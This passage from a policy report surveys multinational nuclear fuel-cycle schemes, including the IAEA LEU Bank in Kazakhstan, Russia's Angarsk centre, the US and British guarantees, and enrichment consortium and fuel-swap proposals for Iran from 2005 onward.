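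The experts compared each option with a national plant under existing safeguards, and they applied two tests. For non-proliferation, they considered five risks:

- diversion of material from the plant
- theft
- leakage of technology
- a secret parallel programme
- breakout by the host state

The IAEA group assessed supply by the strength of the guarantees, the savings for members and the availability of a back-up source. It observed that arrangements had seldom both secured supply and protected technology. Urenco had secured its partners' supply but lost technology to Khan, while Eurodif had protected its technology but left Iran without fuel.

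The group suggested five approaches that governments could introduce gradually:

1. Strengthen the existing market with long-term contracts and government backing, including offers to lease fuel and take it back after use.
2. Create international supply guarantees involving the IAEA, perhaps as the administrator of a fuel bank.
3. Encourage owners to convert national plants into multinational ones voluntarily.
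4. Build new multinational plants, especially regional ones, by voluntary agreement.
5. If nuclear power expanded further, develop stronger shared arrangements for whole regions or continents.

Some of the group's evidence weakened the case for guarantees and new plants. Within two years, one Finnish power station had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies, so the market already protected most customers. The group also expected existing reprocessing plants and those under construction to meet demand for about two decades. It saw more need for shared disposal of used fuel, for which no international market existed. But a fuel-leasing scheme would require an "ironclad guarantee" that the supplier would remove the used fuel, and few governments could easily persuade voters to accept foreign waste.

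The group thought that a country receiving a supply guarantee would renounce sensitive plants at least while its contract lasted. The group did not settle how much research such a country could still do. ElBaradei later put the main ideas in order, starting with fuel guarantees, followed by multinational control of all new enrichment and reprocessing plants, and then conversion of the existing ones.

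### What the proposals asked of customers

Between September 2005 and June 2007, governments, the nuclear industry and an American non-governmental organization, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, put forward eleven schemes. The European Union added a list of criteria for judging them. The table uses Yudin's descriptions to sort the schemes by the conditions they set for customers.

| What a customer would have to accept | Proposals |
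|---|---|
| Giving up enrichment and, in some cases, reprocessing | US fuel reserve (2005); Global Nuclear Energy Partnership as first announced (2006); World Nuclear Association's collective guarantee (2006) |
| Having no sensitive activities under way, without formally renouncing them | Six-country plan by France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, Britain and the United States (2006) |
| Meeting non-proliferation conditions, chiefly safeguards | Russia's global network of fuel centres (2006); Japan's standby system (2006); Britain's enrichment bonds (2006); Russia's centre at Angarsk (2007); Germany's enrichment plant (2007) |
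| Conditions for the IAEA and its members to decide | Nuclear Threat Initiative's fuel bank (2006) |
| Multinational control of every civilian enrichment and reprocessing plant, including the suppliers' own | Austria's plan (2007) |

The industry's guarantee would have obliged other enrichment companies to replace a delivery that one company's government had stopped. But the companies could not bind their own governments, which might all impose the same embargo. Britain tried to address this problem with its enrichment bonds, under which a supplier's government would approve exports in advance and leave the IAEA to decide whether the customer had met the conditions.

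Strict conditions also reduced the value of a guarantee. To qualify under the six-country plan, a country had to accept full safeguards and the Additional Protocol, adhere to safety standards and conduct no sensitive activities. Yudin pointed out that countries meeting these criteria could already buy enrichment on the market. Countries with real reason to fear a supply cut-off would often not have qualified.

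### The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership

The US energy secretary, Samuel Bodman, announced the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership in February 2006. Countries with advanced nuclear industries, or "fuel-cycle states", would provide fuel and reactors to "reactor states", which would refrain from enrichment and reprocessing. The suppliers would also take responsibility for the used fuel, whereas no other scheme made customers a specific offer on waste.

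The plan grew partly out of an American waste problem. By law, the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada could take no more than 63,000 tonnes of used fuel until a second one opened, but the country's existing reactors would discharge at least 100,000. The administration wanted to resume reprocessing, which American policy had discouraged for thirty years, and burn the recovered plutonium in a new type of reactor. It favoured a process that left the plutonium mixed with other highly radioactive elements. Critics thought this would do little to prevent proliferation, and INFCE had concluded much the same about similar mixtures.

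The United States could not offer to take back used fuel soon, because neither the reprocessing technology nor the reactors were ready. Yudin expected their commercial development to take several decades. The Department of Energy's wording was also vague enough to let a supplier leave used fuel at the customer's site.

The Partnership was intended to limit the number of sensitive plants, but its division of countries into suppliers and users gave several of them a motive to build one. Argentina, Australia, Canada and South Africa showed interest in enriching uranium, and South Korea in a new form of reprocessing, because the chance to become a supplier might soon disappear. Yudin did not think the Partnership was the only reason for their interest.

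The United States dropped the demand to renounce enrichment and reprocessing before it opened the Partnership to new members in September 2007, and about 25 countries had joined by early 2009. American officials then sought pledges from individual countries, offering help with finance, infrastructure and training. In January 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed in a bilateral deal to forgo both enrichment and reprocessing, which many governments had refused to accept as a general rule. The Obama administration cancelled the Partnership and turned its international side into a discussion forum, the International Framework for Nuclear Energy Cooperation.

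### Germany's plan for an international site

In May 2007 Germany proposed an enrichment plant on land that the IAEA would administer, a plan it later named the Multilateral Enrichment Sanctuary Project. A host country with no enrichment of its own would cede administration of a site, and certain sovereign rights over it, to the agency. A group of interested countries would then invite their companies to finance, build and run a commercial plant there.

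The IAEA would license and inspect the plant and control its imports and exports. It would release enriched uranium to any customer, inside or outside the group, that met criteria its board had set in advance. The technology would be a black box that only its supplier could open for maintenance. Participating countries would remain free to develop enrichment at home.

This design addressed the weakness that Iran had discovered in Eurodif, because the host state would have no legal power to stop a delivery. It was less convincing on breakout, because the IAEA would have no army to defend the site and the black box would not stop the host from seizing the plant. Choosing a country without enrichment avoided favouring an existing supplier, but it would put a plant capable of making bomb material in a country that had never had one.

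Yudin doubted that Germany would easily find a host country, since the host also had to be politically stable, accessible and in good standing under the NPT. Commercial demand was weak too, because existing enrichment capacity exceeded the world's needs. In January 2010 Ellen Tauscher, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said she was sceptical of internationally controlled enrichment centres. The German plan was still a proposal in 2011.

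### Russia's centre at Angarsk

Russia was the only country to set up a new multinational enrichment company in these years. It had offered Iran a joint enrichment venture in 2005, and in January 2006 President Vladimir Putin proposed a worldwide system of fuel centres. Sergei Kiriyenko, the head of Russia's nuclear agency, wanted one enrichment centre in Russia and three to five across the world's major regions. Russia and Kazakhstan signed the agreement creating the International Uranium Enrichment Centre on 10 May 2007.

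The Centre is a company that has no centrifuges of its own and buys enrichment from a Russian state plant at Angarsk in Siberia, which had served foreign customers since the 1980s. In 2009 the plant had a capacity of about 2.6 million SWU a year, enough for about 375 tonnes of reactor fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent. It was the smallest of Russia's four enrichment plants.

A Russian state company, Tekhsnabexport, began with 90 per cent of the shares, and Kazakhstan's state uranium company, Kazatomprom, with 10. Russia was willing to sell up to 39 per cent to new members but would always keep at least 51. To join, a government would reach an agreement with Russia and Kazakhstan and name a company to buy the shares. Members would receive guaranteed access to enriched uranium or a share of the profits. The founding agreement denied foreign shareholders access to Russian enrichment technology.

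Russian officials gave different accounts of what else members had to accept. According to an early description, members should not be planning sensitive plants of their own, but Kiriyenko told the IAEA in 2008 that the Centre was open "without any political preconditions". *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Yudin, 2011) reports that Ukraine had become a shareholder by 2011, that Armenia was due to buy shares that year and that Russia expected Mongolia to join.

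The arrangement limits proliferation much as Eurodif did, but Russia's partners lack the veto that each Urenco government has. Even together, the foreign shareholders would hold only a minority of the shares, and Russia owns the plant.

In 2022 Russia, the Centre's host, invaded Ukraine, one of its shareholders. It is unclear how the Centre operates under the sanctions that followed, or whether Ukraine can still use its shares. Sanctions by other governments could also cut members off from their fuel even if Russia is willing to deliver it, a risk that supply guarantees do not usually address.

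### How customer states answered

Many governments saw the proposals as an attempt to take away a right and protect the existing suppliers. Buyelwa Sonjica, South Africa's minister for minerals and energy, warned against creating "another kind of cartel". A South African ambassador later said that shared arrangements should not "even hint" that countries should give up their rights under Article IV. Iran's representative to the IAEA, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, said the agency's planned fuel bank would lead to "nuclear apartheid". Japan, which had an enrichment plant but did not export enrichment services, also objected to a plan that seemed limited to six suppliers.

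The IAEA's board approved three schemes between 2009 and 2011. The first was Russia's reserve of fuel at Angarsk, approved in 2009 by 23 votes to 8, with 3 abstentions. Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela voted against. A year later the board approved the IAEA's own fuel bank by 28 votes to none, with 6 abstentions. Opposition had softened, but less than the totals suggest, because Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained and Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia were no longer on the board. The board approved Britain's guarantee in March 2011, with eight abstentions.

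A survey of East and South-East Asia found more favourable views. Yudin sent a questionnaire to fourteen countries and Taiwan, and received completed copies from Indonesia, Japan, Mongolia, Myanmar, the Philippines, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand. All eight thought that multilateral approaches could reduce proliferation. They also rated specific schemes from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). The table gives the average scores for seven of the schemes.

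| Scheme | Feasibility | Effect against proliferation | Economic benefit | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel guarantees for countries that forswear enrichment and reprocessing | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| The same guarantees for countries that do not | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| IAEA-administered enrichment plant on extraterritorial land | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Regional enrichment plant using a black box | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
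| Regional enrichment plant with shared technology | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Leasing fuel and taking it back after use | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Conversion of all national plants to multinational ones | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The respondents preferred guarantees that required a renunciation, which is surprising given the speeches in Vienna and New York. They were most enthusiastic about help with used fuel, which none of the schemes then going ahead offered. Japan was the only respondent with enrichment and reprocessing plants, and it rated converting them negatively on every measure.

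Eight replies are too few to be conclusive, especially as they did not represent official positions. Malaysia, which had voted against the Russian reserve, did not answer, so the survey may have missed the strongest critics. But the survey suggests that the Non-Aligned Movement's public position concealed differences among its members. Some countries with no plans to enrich uranium may have thought they would lose little by promising not to.

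### Was participation voluntary?

The sponsors replied that no country had to take part. Charles Curtis, who chaired an IAEA meeting on fuel assurances in 2006, said that a country could use such a scheme without having to give up its rights under the NPT. The Nuclear Threat Initiative described its fuel bank as support for a "sovereign choice" to rely on foreign fuel.

This was a good answer for the schemes that the board approved. None of them required a country to renounce enrichment permanently, and a government that disliked the terms could keep buying on the market. The charge of a cartel was also exaggerated, since customers could choose among several enrichment companies. Yudin noted that opponents rarely offered another way to deal with the spread of sensitive plants.

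The critics still had reason to be suspicious. President Bush's proposal of 2004 and the early American and industry schemes had made renunciation a condition of help. ElBaradei presented voluntary guarantees as the first stage of a plan that would end in multinational control of every plant. Customers could reasonably fear that the later stages would apply to newcomers while existing suppliers kept control of their own plants. According to Yudin, no owner of the technology had shown any willingness to seriously discuss converting its own plants to multinational control.

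The schemes were voluntary, which also limited what they could achieve. A government that wanted enrichment for prestige, profit or a future weapons option could stay out. At best, a shared alternative would make it harder for that government to justify building a national plant.

### Which proposals survived

By 2011 governments were pursuing four of the schemes: the Angarsk centre, Russia's fuel reserve at the same site, the IAEA's fuel bank (now in Kazakhstan) and Britain's export guarantee. The United States was also preparing a fuel reserve. Its Global Nuclear Energy Partnership continued only as a discussion forum.

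ElBaradei left the IAEA in 2009. His successor, Yukiya Amano, rarely mentioned multilateral control, and the agency concentrated on voluntary back-up supplies. The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011 revived doubts about nuclear power, whose expected growth had been one of the main arguments for shared plants.

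## Fuel banks: the IAEA reserve in Kazakhstan and its counterparts

The IAEA LEU Bank is a reserve of low-enriched uranium (LEU), kept in sixty steel cylinders at Oskemen, also called Ust-Kamenogorsk, in north-eastern Kazakhstan. It sells to countries that have lost their normal supply and cannot find another. Russia and the United States hold similar reserves, and Britain offers a supply guarantee but holds no stock to back it.

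### Who owns the uranium and who may buy it

The IAEA owns the uranium, and Kazakhstan provides the building that stores it, on the site of the Ulba Metallurgical Plant. The host agreement, printed in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016), bars Kazakh authorities from searching, requisitioning or confiscating the agency's property. Plant staff, Kazakh regulators and emergency crews may enter to do their jobs, but anyone else needs the consent of the IAEA's director general. Kazakhstan bears most of the storage costs and charges the agency one euro a year.

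These terms give the IAEA a much stronger legal position than Iran had as a shareholder in Eurodif. The agency's practical position is weaker than its legal one, because Kazakhstan guards the site and is landlocked. Cylinders have to cross Russia or China to reach most customers, and the IAEA has transit agreements with both.

A country that wants to buy from the Bank must meet five conditions, which the IAEA lists on its website:

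- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of LEU to a nuclear power plant.
- The country cannot obtain LEU on the market, from another government or by any other means.
- The IAEA's latest safeguards report found no diversion of declared nuclear material there.
- The IAEA's board is not considering any safeguards issue concerning the country.
- The country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which will cover the LEU it receives.

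The director general decides whether a request meets the conditions and keeps the board informed. The board does not vote on individual sales, so a hostile majority cannot refuse one directly, but it can still make a country ineligible by taking up a safeguards issue. In *From Theory to Reality*, a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Harvey argued that the board's 35 members could vote down a spurious accusation but conceded that a government such as Iran's might not regard the agency as neutral.

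The buyer may use the LEU only to make fuel for a power reactor. It may not enrich the material further, reprocess it or pass it on without the IAEA's agreement. It does not have to adopt the Additional Protocol or give up enrichment. Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the agency's safeguards department, thought it remarkable that the eligibility criteria then under discussion omitted safety and security. The model supply agreement covers both, and Rauf (2015) considered its terms stricter than any country's export controls.

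The buyer pays the full cost of restocking before the cylinders leave, even if a shortage has pushed prices up. The Bank therefore protects customers against suppliers refusing to sell, but not against high prices. Rauf put the cost of filling the Bank at $130 million or more, which would be over $40 million for each of the three reactor reloads it was meant to hold. Restocking also takes time. The agency signed its first purchase contracts in 2018 and received the last cylinders in December 2019, so a second country that needed fuel soon afterwards might find the Bank partly empty.

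The bank at Oskemen supplies uranium hexafluoride, which a fabrication plant must make into fuel rods for the customer's type of reactor. A country in a dispute with its fuel manufacturer would still need to find a new one.

### From the first pledge to a full store

In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative offered the IAEA $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a fuel bank, provided that within two years governments contributed another $100 million and the IAEA's board approved the bank. Kuwait did not make the last pledge until March 2009, and the Initiative had to extend its deadline three times. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency lists the contributions.

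| Donor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | $50 million |
| United States | $49 million |
| European Union | €24.4 million |
| Kuwait | $10 million |
| United Arab Emirates | $10 million |
| Norway | $5 million |
| Kazakhstan | $400,000, plus the site and services |

The board approved the Bank on 3 December 2010 with no votes against. The secretariat had worked to reassure customer states, and its plan stated that the right to receive LEU "shall not require giving up the right" to a national fuel cycle. Horner reports in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* that an American official said preventing proliferation was paramount for Washington, while some other supporters saw the Bank only as an insurance policy. India voted in favour and said it would like to take part as a supplier, although it could not buy from the Bank because it does not accept safeguards on all its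 nuclear plants.

Kazakhstan offered a site in July 2011 but did not sign the host agreement with the IAEA until 27 August 2015. Rauf attributed the delay to both sides' inexperience and the agency's demands. Another dispute concerned "flags", officials' term for the conditions that supplier governments attach to their uranium. Some suppliers wanted the IAEA to ask for their consent before each sale from the Bank. The secretariat objected that this would defeat the Bank's purpose, because those governments could block a delivery for political reasons.

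The IAEA bought the uranium from France's Orano and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom. Orano's 32 cylinders took more than four weeks to travel by lorry to a French port, by ship to Russia and by train to Oskemen. The Bank opened when they arrived on 17 October 2019, and Kazatomprom delivered the other 28 on 10 December. Kazatomprom's uranium came from Kazakh mines, but Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* notes that a Russian plant had enriched it. Nearly half of the reserve, which was meant to protect countries from dependence on a single supplier, had therefore been enriched by Russia.

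At the opening, the IAEA (2019) said that the donors' $150 million would cover the estimated costs for 20 years, or about $7.5 million a year including the uranium. In 2015 it had said the money would last ten years, and in 2021 it gave the end date as 2036. The host agreement is valid for ten years, according to Rauf. It entered into force on 31 January 2017, so it must be extended within weeks for the Bank to stay at Oskemen as planned.

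### How much fuel the Bank holds

The IAEA describes the stock as 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride. Uranium makes up about 68 per cent of the compound's mass (238 of 352 atomic mass units), so 90 tonnes would contain about 61 tonnes of uranium.

JAEA, however, gives the stock as 90 tonnes of uranium, and judging by the number of cylinders, that is probably the weight of the uranium alone. A standard cylinder of the type used at Oskemen holds up to about 2.28 tonnes of hexafluoride. The IAEA says that the cylinders arrived full, and sixty full ones would hold 137 tonnes of hexafluoride, including 92 tonnes of uranium.

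The IAEA estimates that the stock would fill the core of one 1,000-megawatt reactor, or provide three reloads, since operators usually replace only part of the core at a time. The 96 American reactors together need about 2,000 tonnes of LEU a year, according to *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. That is about 21 tonnes per reactor, so the Bank could keep an average one running for a little over four years, or about three if the lower figure of 61 tonnes is correct.

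The stock is tiny compared with world demand. Rauf estimated in 2015 that the market supplied more than 380 reloads a year, so the bank's three reloads would meet world demand for about three days. Producing 90 tonnes of LEU enriched to 4.95 per cent, the highest level the host agreement allows, takes roughly 0.7 million SWU (with tails of 0.25 per cent). Urenco's plants could do that work in about two weeks.

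The Bank is therefore insurance for one or two countries with a few reactors each, and could not make up for the loss of a major supplier. The IAEA deliberately kept the Bank small because it had promised not to distort the market.

### The Russian, American and British schemes

| Scheme | Owner of the material | Size | Who decides on release | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA LEU Bank | IAEA | 90 tonnes | IAEA director general | No other source of LEU; comprehensive safeguards; no open safeguards issue |
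| Russian reserve at Angarsk | Russia, until it transfers a batch to the IAEA for the customer | 120 tonnes | IAEA director general, who then asks Russia to deliver | Non-commercial disruption; comprehensive safeguards; no open safeguards issue |
| American Assured Fuel Supply | US government | About 230 tonnes | US energy secretary, with the State Department's agreement for foreign customers | No other source of LEU; good non-proliferation credentials; purchase through an American company |
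| British guarantee | No stock | None | Supplier's government must license the export once the IAEA director general certifies the customer | NPT membership; comprehensive safeguards; no diversion and no open safeguards issue |

Russia filled its reserve by December 2010 and pays for its upkeep. Nuclear Engineering International valued the uranium at about $250 million. A customer would pay the market price and collect the material at St Petersburg. Russia agreed in advance to follow the IAEA director general's decision, which in principle keeps Russian politics out of the sale. But the uranium is in Siberia, and the IAEA could do little if Russia broke the agreement.

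The British guarantee, which grew out of the enrichment bonds, has the same weakness. Harvey acknowledged that no court could punish a supplier's government for breaking its promise. He thought the IAEA's certificate would still be useful, because it would expose a refusal as purely political. This might restrain a government that valued its reputation as a supplier, but probably not one in a serious conflict with the customer.

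The American reserve is the largest and the least international. Contractors diluted 17.4 tonnes of surplus HEU to about 290 tonnes of LEU, some 60 tonnes of which paid for the work. The notice in the Federal Register (2011) that opened the reserve gave the IAEA no part in decisions. At the request of Congress, it also let American power stations apply, although the original 2005 plan was for foreign customers only. A later notice, in the Federal Register (2013), placed the stock at a Westinghouse site in South Carolina and set out what applicants had to submit, including evidence that they could not otherwise get LEU in time.

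Congress has since moved the reserve further towards domestic needs, though foreign customers remain eligible. The Nuclear Fuel Security Act of 2023, codified in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, requires the energy department to expand the reserve using only American uranium or, where that is not feasible, uranium from allies.

No country appears to have drawn on any of the four schemes by late 2026. The evidence is strongest for the LEU Bank, where the Ulba plant told Kazakh media that nobody had requested the uranium since the store was filled in 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. For the other three, the only evidence is that no release has been reported. The Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025) reports that an IAEA team reviewed the LEU Bank's safety and security in September 2025 and was pleased with how the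 bank was working.

### Does an unused reserve change decisions?

Supporters do not regard the Bank's lack of use as a failure. The IAEA's planning memo described it as "designed to be used rarely", and supporters argue that, like insurance, it is worth having even if it is never needed, because it gives governments the confidence to rely on imported fuel. Sam Nunn, co-chairman of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, said in 2010 that it gave countries an alternative to enriching uranium themselves. The Bank is also cheap, and the IAEA could sell the uranium if it ever closed the Bank.

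Sceptics answer that the market was already supplying every customer in good standing, and that no government is known to have given up enrichment because of the Bank. The United Arab Emirates, one of the donors, did renounce enrichment, but it did so almost two years before the board approved the Bank and a decade before any uranium arrived.

The supporters' claim is hard to test, because a government that never builds an enrichment plant seldom explains why. Most newcomers to nuclear power would have found such a plant far too expensive anyway. Harvey expected the reserves to reassure only countries that wanted nuclear power solely for electricity, which would mean the Bank mainly influences the countries of least concern.

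Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the first serious test of the fuel banks. Russia has about 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, according to an estimate quoted by GAO, and four companies, including the Russian one, have more than 99 per cent. Many Western customers wanted to stop buying from Russia, and in August 2024 the United States banned imports of Russian LEU, though it can grant waivers until the end of 2027.

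The market adjusted, but slowly. The Euratom Supply Agency's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) found that European utilities had made significant progress in moving away from Russian supply, but warned that dependence remained. Russia still provided about 20 per cent of the enrichment that American utilities bought in 2024. Ukraine replaced Russian fuel with Westinghouse assemblies, which a stock of hexafluoride could not have provided on its own. None of these customers turned to the LEU Bank. The United States was ineligible because, as a recognized nuclear-weapon state, it has no comprehensive safeguards agreement.

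This supports the sceptics' point about the market, but it was a mild test of the Bank. Buyers mostly left Russian suppliers by choice, had years to do it and could obtain waivers when they found no alternative. The Bank exists to help a small country whose supplier suddenly cuts it off and which other suppliers refuse to serve. No such case has arisen since 2022. All the reserves together would be far too small to cover a sudden end to all Russian exports.

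When the war in Ukraine threatened fuel supplies, the countries that could afford it paid for capacity under their own or their allies' control. In January 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced $2.7 billion over ten years for domestic enrichment, eighteen times the budget of the LEU Bank. Urenco is expanding its plants, and Congress has tied the American reserve to domestic and allied uranium. The war has also weakened the case for the Russian reserve, since a customer worried about political interference has little reason to trust a stock in Siberia.

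In June 2026 RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reported that Kazakhstan had been mentioned as a possible custodian of Iran's enriched uranium under a deal between Tehran and Washington. The Bank could not take this material because its current host agreement limits it to sixty cylinders, all now full, and to uranium enriched to no more than 4.95 per cent, whereas Iran's stock includes HEU. Kazakhstan would need a separate store and a new agreement, though it could reuse the existing terms on ownership, access and immunity from seizure.

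## An enrichment consortium for Iran: proposals from 2005 to 2026

In September 2005 the IAEA's board found that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement by hiding nuclear work. From that year on, diplomats and academics proposed arrangements specifically for Iran. Under some, Iran would enrich uranium jointly with other countries, and under others it would hand uranium to a foreign custodian.

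Most of these proposals met disagreement over where enrichment would take place. Western governments feared that Iran would seize a plant on its own soil, or learn enough there to build a secret one. Iran insisted that its right under the NPT included enriching at home, and its experience with Eurodif had made it distrust plants abroad.

### Russia's offer of a joint plant

In August 2005 Britain, France and Germany offered Iran assured fuel supplies and a reserve stock in a third country. Iran rejected the offer within days because the offer did not recognize a right to enrich, according to the Arms Control Association's *Official Proposals on the Iranian Nuclear Issue, 2003-2013*. That October Russia tried to improve on the European offer by offering Iran part-ownership of a centrifuge plant in Russia.

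Iran would still process its own uranium ore, but Russian staff would enrich the uranium. The fuel would go to Bushehr, the power reactor that Russia was building in Iran. All the used fuel would return to Russia, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Russia’s Nuclear Deal with Iran* (2006) explains. A Russian embassy official said that Iran would get no access to centrifuge technology even if its officials visited the plant, according to Arms Control Today's *New Iran Talks Set, but Prospects Gloomy*.

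Moscow required Iran to permanently freeze its own enrichment. Ali Larijani, then secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran might join foreign projects, but only to supplement its own programme. Another Iranian negotiator suggested that the Russian plan could help Iran improve its own centrifuges, which was the opposite of what Moscow intended. Many Iranians also saw no sense in paying for enrichment that gave Iranian scientists nothing to do.

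President Bush endorsed the plan in January 2006, provided that Russia made all the fuel on its own soil. Some American critics thought it too lenient because Iran would keep its enrichment equipment. Matthew Bunn of Harvard also pointed out that Iranian uranium contained a lot of molybdenum, a contaminant that could clog Russian centrifuges.

Iran rejected Russia's offer in March 2006. The offer would in effect have made Iran a partner in another venture like Eurodif, with Russia as the host that could cut off its supply of enriched uranium. Russia used much the same model the following year for its enrichment centre at Angarsk.

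### Iran's offers of foreign partners at home

Iran had made its own offer a month before Russia did. Its new president, Ahmadinejad (2005), told the UN General Assembly in *President of the Islamic Republic of Iran Dr. Mahmood Ahmadinejad speech* that foreign companies and governments could become partners in enrichment in Iran. He called this a step beyond what the NPT required. He also argued that nuclear power without the fuel cycle was "an empty proposition", because suppliers had often suspended fuel contracts for political reasons and no binding international instrument guaranteed delivery.

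Larijani said that foreign investment would provide "maximum transparency". But Iran did not specify how much of the plant the partners would own, whether they would help run it or whose centrifuges it would use. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran’s President Refuses to Forgo Atomic Activities* reported that the offer was too vague to convince diplomats that Iran would change course. Partners who invested in the plant without controlling it could not have prevented a diversion, though they might have noticed one.

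In May 2008 Iran sent a broader package to the six powers then negotiating with it (Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States), according to the Arms Control Association's *Proposals Offered on Iranian Nuclear Program*. The package proposed enrichment consortiums in several parts of the world, including Iran. The six powers were demanding that Iran suspend enrichment, and the package contained little about limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Talks in Geneva that July were inconclusive.

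### Designs for a multinational plant in Iran

John Thomson, a retired British diplomat, and Geoffrey Forden, a physicist at MIT, worked out the details that Iran had left open. They proposed a holding company owned by governments, initially Iran, Britain, France and Germany, and perhaps Russia. It would lease the Natanz enrichment plant and its existing centrifuges from Iran, and newer centrifuges from Urenco. The company would own the enriched uranium and sell it at market prices to any country under full safeguards.

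Every shareholder would have staff in the plant's management. *Iran as a Pioneer Case for Multilateral Nuclear Arrangements* (Thomson and Forden, 2006) added that Western technicians would be present around the clock and that Iran would pledge not to enrich anywhere else. Iran would thus get enrichment on its own soil, and its partners would see everything that happened in the plant.

The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis objected in *Centrifuges & Limited Enrichment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006) that Iran could nationalize the plant, throw out the inspectors and start making highly enriched uranium. He thought this unlikely but serious. Thomson and Forden had suggested building self-destruct mechanisms into the plant. Lewis doubted that any large industrial plant had them, and half-seriously suggested removing some of the earth above the underground halls to make them easier to bomb.

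Thomson later answered that foreign staff would make both secret work and expropriation harder, and that Iran would have trouble copying black-box machines. Expelling the staff would have given unmistakable warning. But making the machines black boxes would not have prevented their seizure, and seizure would have been more dangerous with Urenco machines. One of Urenco's most modern centrifuges does about as much work as a hundred of Iran's first-generation machines, according to figures in *Agreeing on Limits for Iran’s Centrifuge Program* (Glaser, Mian and colleagues, 2014).

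Lewis's article also reproduced a critique of a separate proposal to let Iran run a small national plant. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, warned in the critique that working at a declared plant would teach Iranians how to run a secret one, including how to avoid the leaks that might reveal it. The same risk applies to a shared plant if Iranians help operate it.

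Thomson and Forden's design required the United States to accept centrifuges in Iran, but the Bush administration held that Iran should not operate even one. By 2014 Iran had installed about 19,000 and was negotiating over how many it could keep. Glaser and colleagues, a Princeton group that included the former Iranian negotiator Hossein Mousavian, proposed freezing Iran's capacity at about its current level for five years while governments planned a regional plant to replace the national one.

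They suggested that no country should both make the centrifuges and host the plant. Iran would therefore have had to give up part of what it wanted. A regional plant using Iran's new centrifuges, as they envisaged, would have to be outside Iran, while a plant in Iran would have to use centrifuges supplied by another country as black boxes.

The Princeton group also explained why a useful plant is hard to make safe. Fuelling the Bushehr reactor alone would take about 100,000 SWU a year, more than ten times the capacity of Iran's working centrifuges. Turning reactor fuel enriched to 3.4 per cent into enough HEU for one bomb takes about 1,500 SWU. If Iran seized a plant big enough for Bushehr and reconnected its centrifuges, it could do that work in under a week. A much smaller plant would be safer but would have little commercial purpose. Arms Control Wonk (2014) doubted that a shared plant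 using Iranian machines would make economic sense, though it could help Iran save face.

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and the six powers limited Iran's national programme but did not create a shared one. Some of the agreement's main restrictions were to start lapsing after ten years. According to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, researchers proposed using the decade to turn Natanz into a multinational plant with some of Iran's neighbours and one or more of the six powers. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, before any conversion had begun.

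### The fuel swaps of 2009 and 2010

The fuel swaps would have moved uranium out of Iran but left its centrifuges there, under Iranian ownership and control. In June 2009 Iran asked the IAEA for help refuelling a research reactor in Tehran that made medical isotopes. The United States saw this as a chance to shrink Iran's stock of LEU.

Iran would export 1,200 kg of LEU, about 80 per cent of its stock, in one batch before the end of the year. Russia would enrich it to about 20 per cent, and France would make it into some 120 kg of reactor fuel, for delivery about a year after the agreement. Neither country would share its technology with Iran.

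The size of the batch mattered because it determined whether Iran would keep enough LEU for a bomb. At 4 per cent enrichment, 1,200 kg of LEU could yield about 44 kg of 90 per cent uranium, if the tails were no richer than natural uranium. The 300 kg left in Iran could yield only about 11 kg, less than the 15 to 20 kg that the Institute for Science and International Security had said was enough for a bomb. Iran would have needed time to make more LEU before it could build a weapon.

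Iranian officials agreed in principle on 1 October. But Iran would have to hand over its uranium about a year before it received any fuel, and many politicians in Tehran opposed the deal, partly because they opposed Ahmadinejad. The six powers offered a political guarantee of delivery and suggested that the IAEA hold the LEU in a third country until the fuel arrived. Iran proposed sending the LEU out in stages, or swapping 400 kg at a time on Kish, an Iranian island in the Persian Gulf. This would have protected Iran if the fuel was not delivered, but it would have left most of the stock in Iran during the exchange.

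In February 2010 Iran began enriching some uranium to 20 per cent itself. Brazil and Turkey then revived the swap, and on 17 May Iran agreed to place 1,200 kg of uranium in Turkey within a month. Iran would keep legal ownership, and Turkey would return it if the fuel did not arrive within a year.

These terms largely addressed Iran's worry about delivery. France, Russia and the United States rejected the deal, mainly because Iran had kept producing LEU, which made 1,200 kg a smaller share of its stock, and because the deal did not stop enrichment to 20 per cent. As recently as April, President Obama had written to the Brazilian and Turkish leaders that exporting 1,200 kg would build confidence, so Iran had some grounds to complain about the refusal. In 2012 the six powers asked Iran to send all its 20 per cent uranium abroad under IAEA custody, but Iran preferred to convert it at home into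 a form that was harder to enrich.

### The regional consortium of 2025

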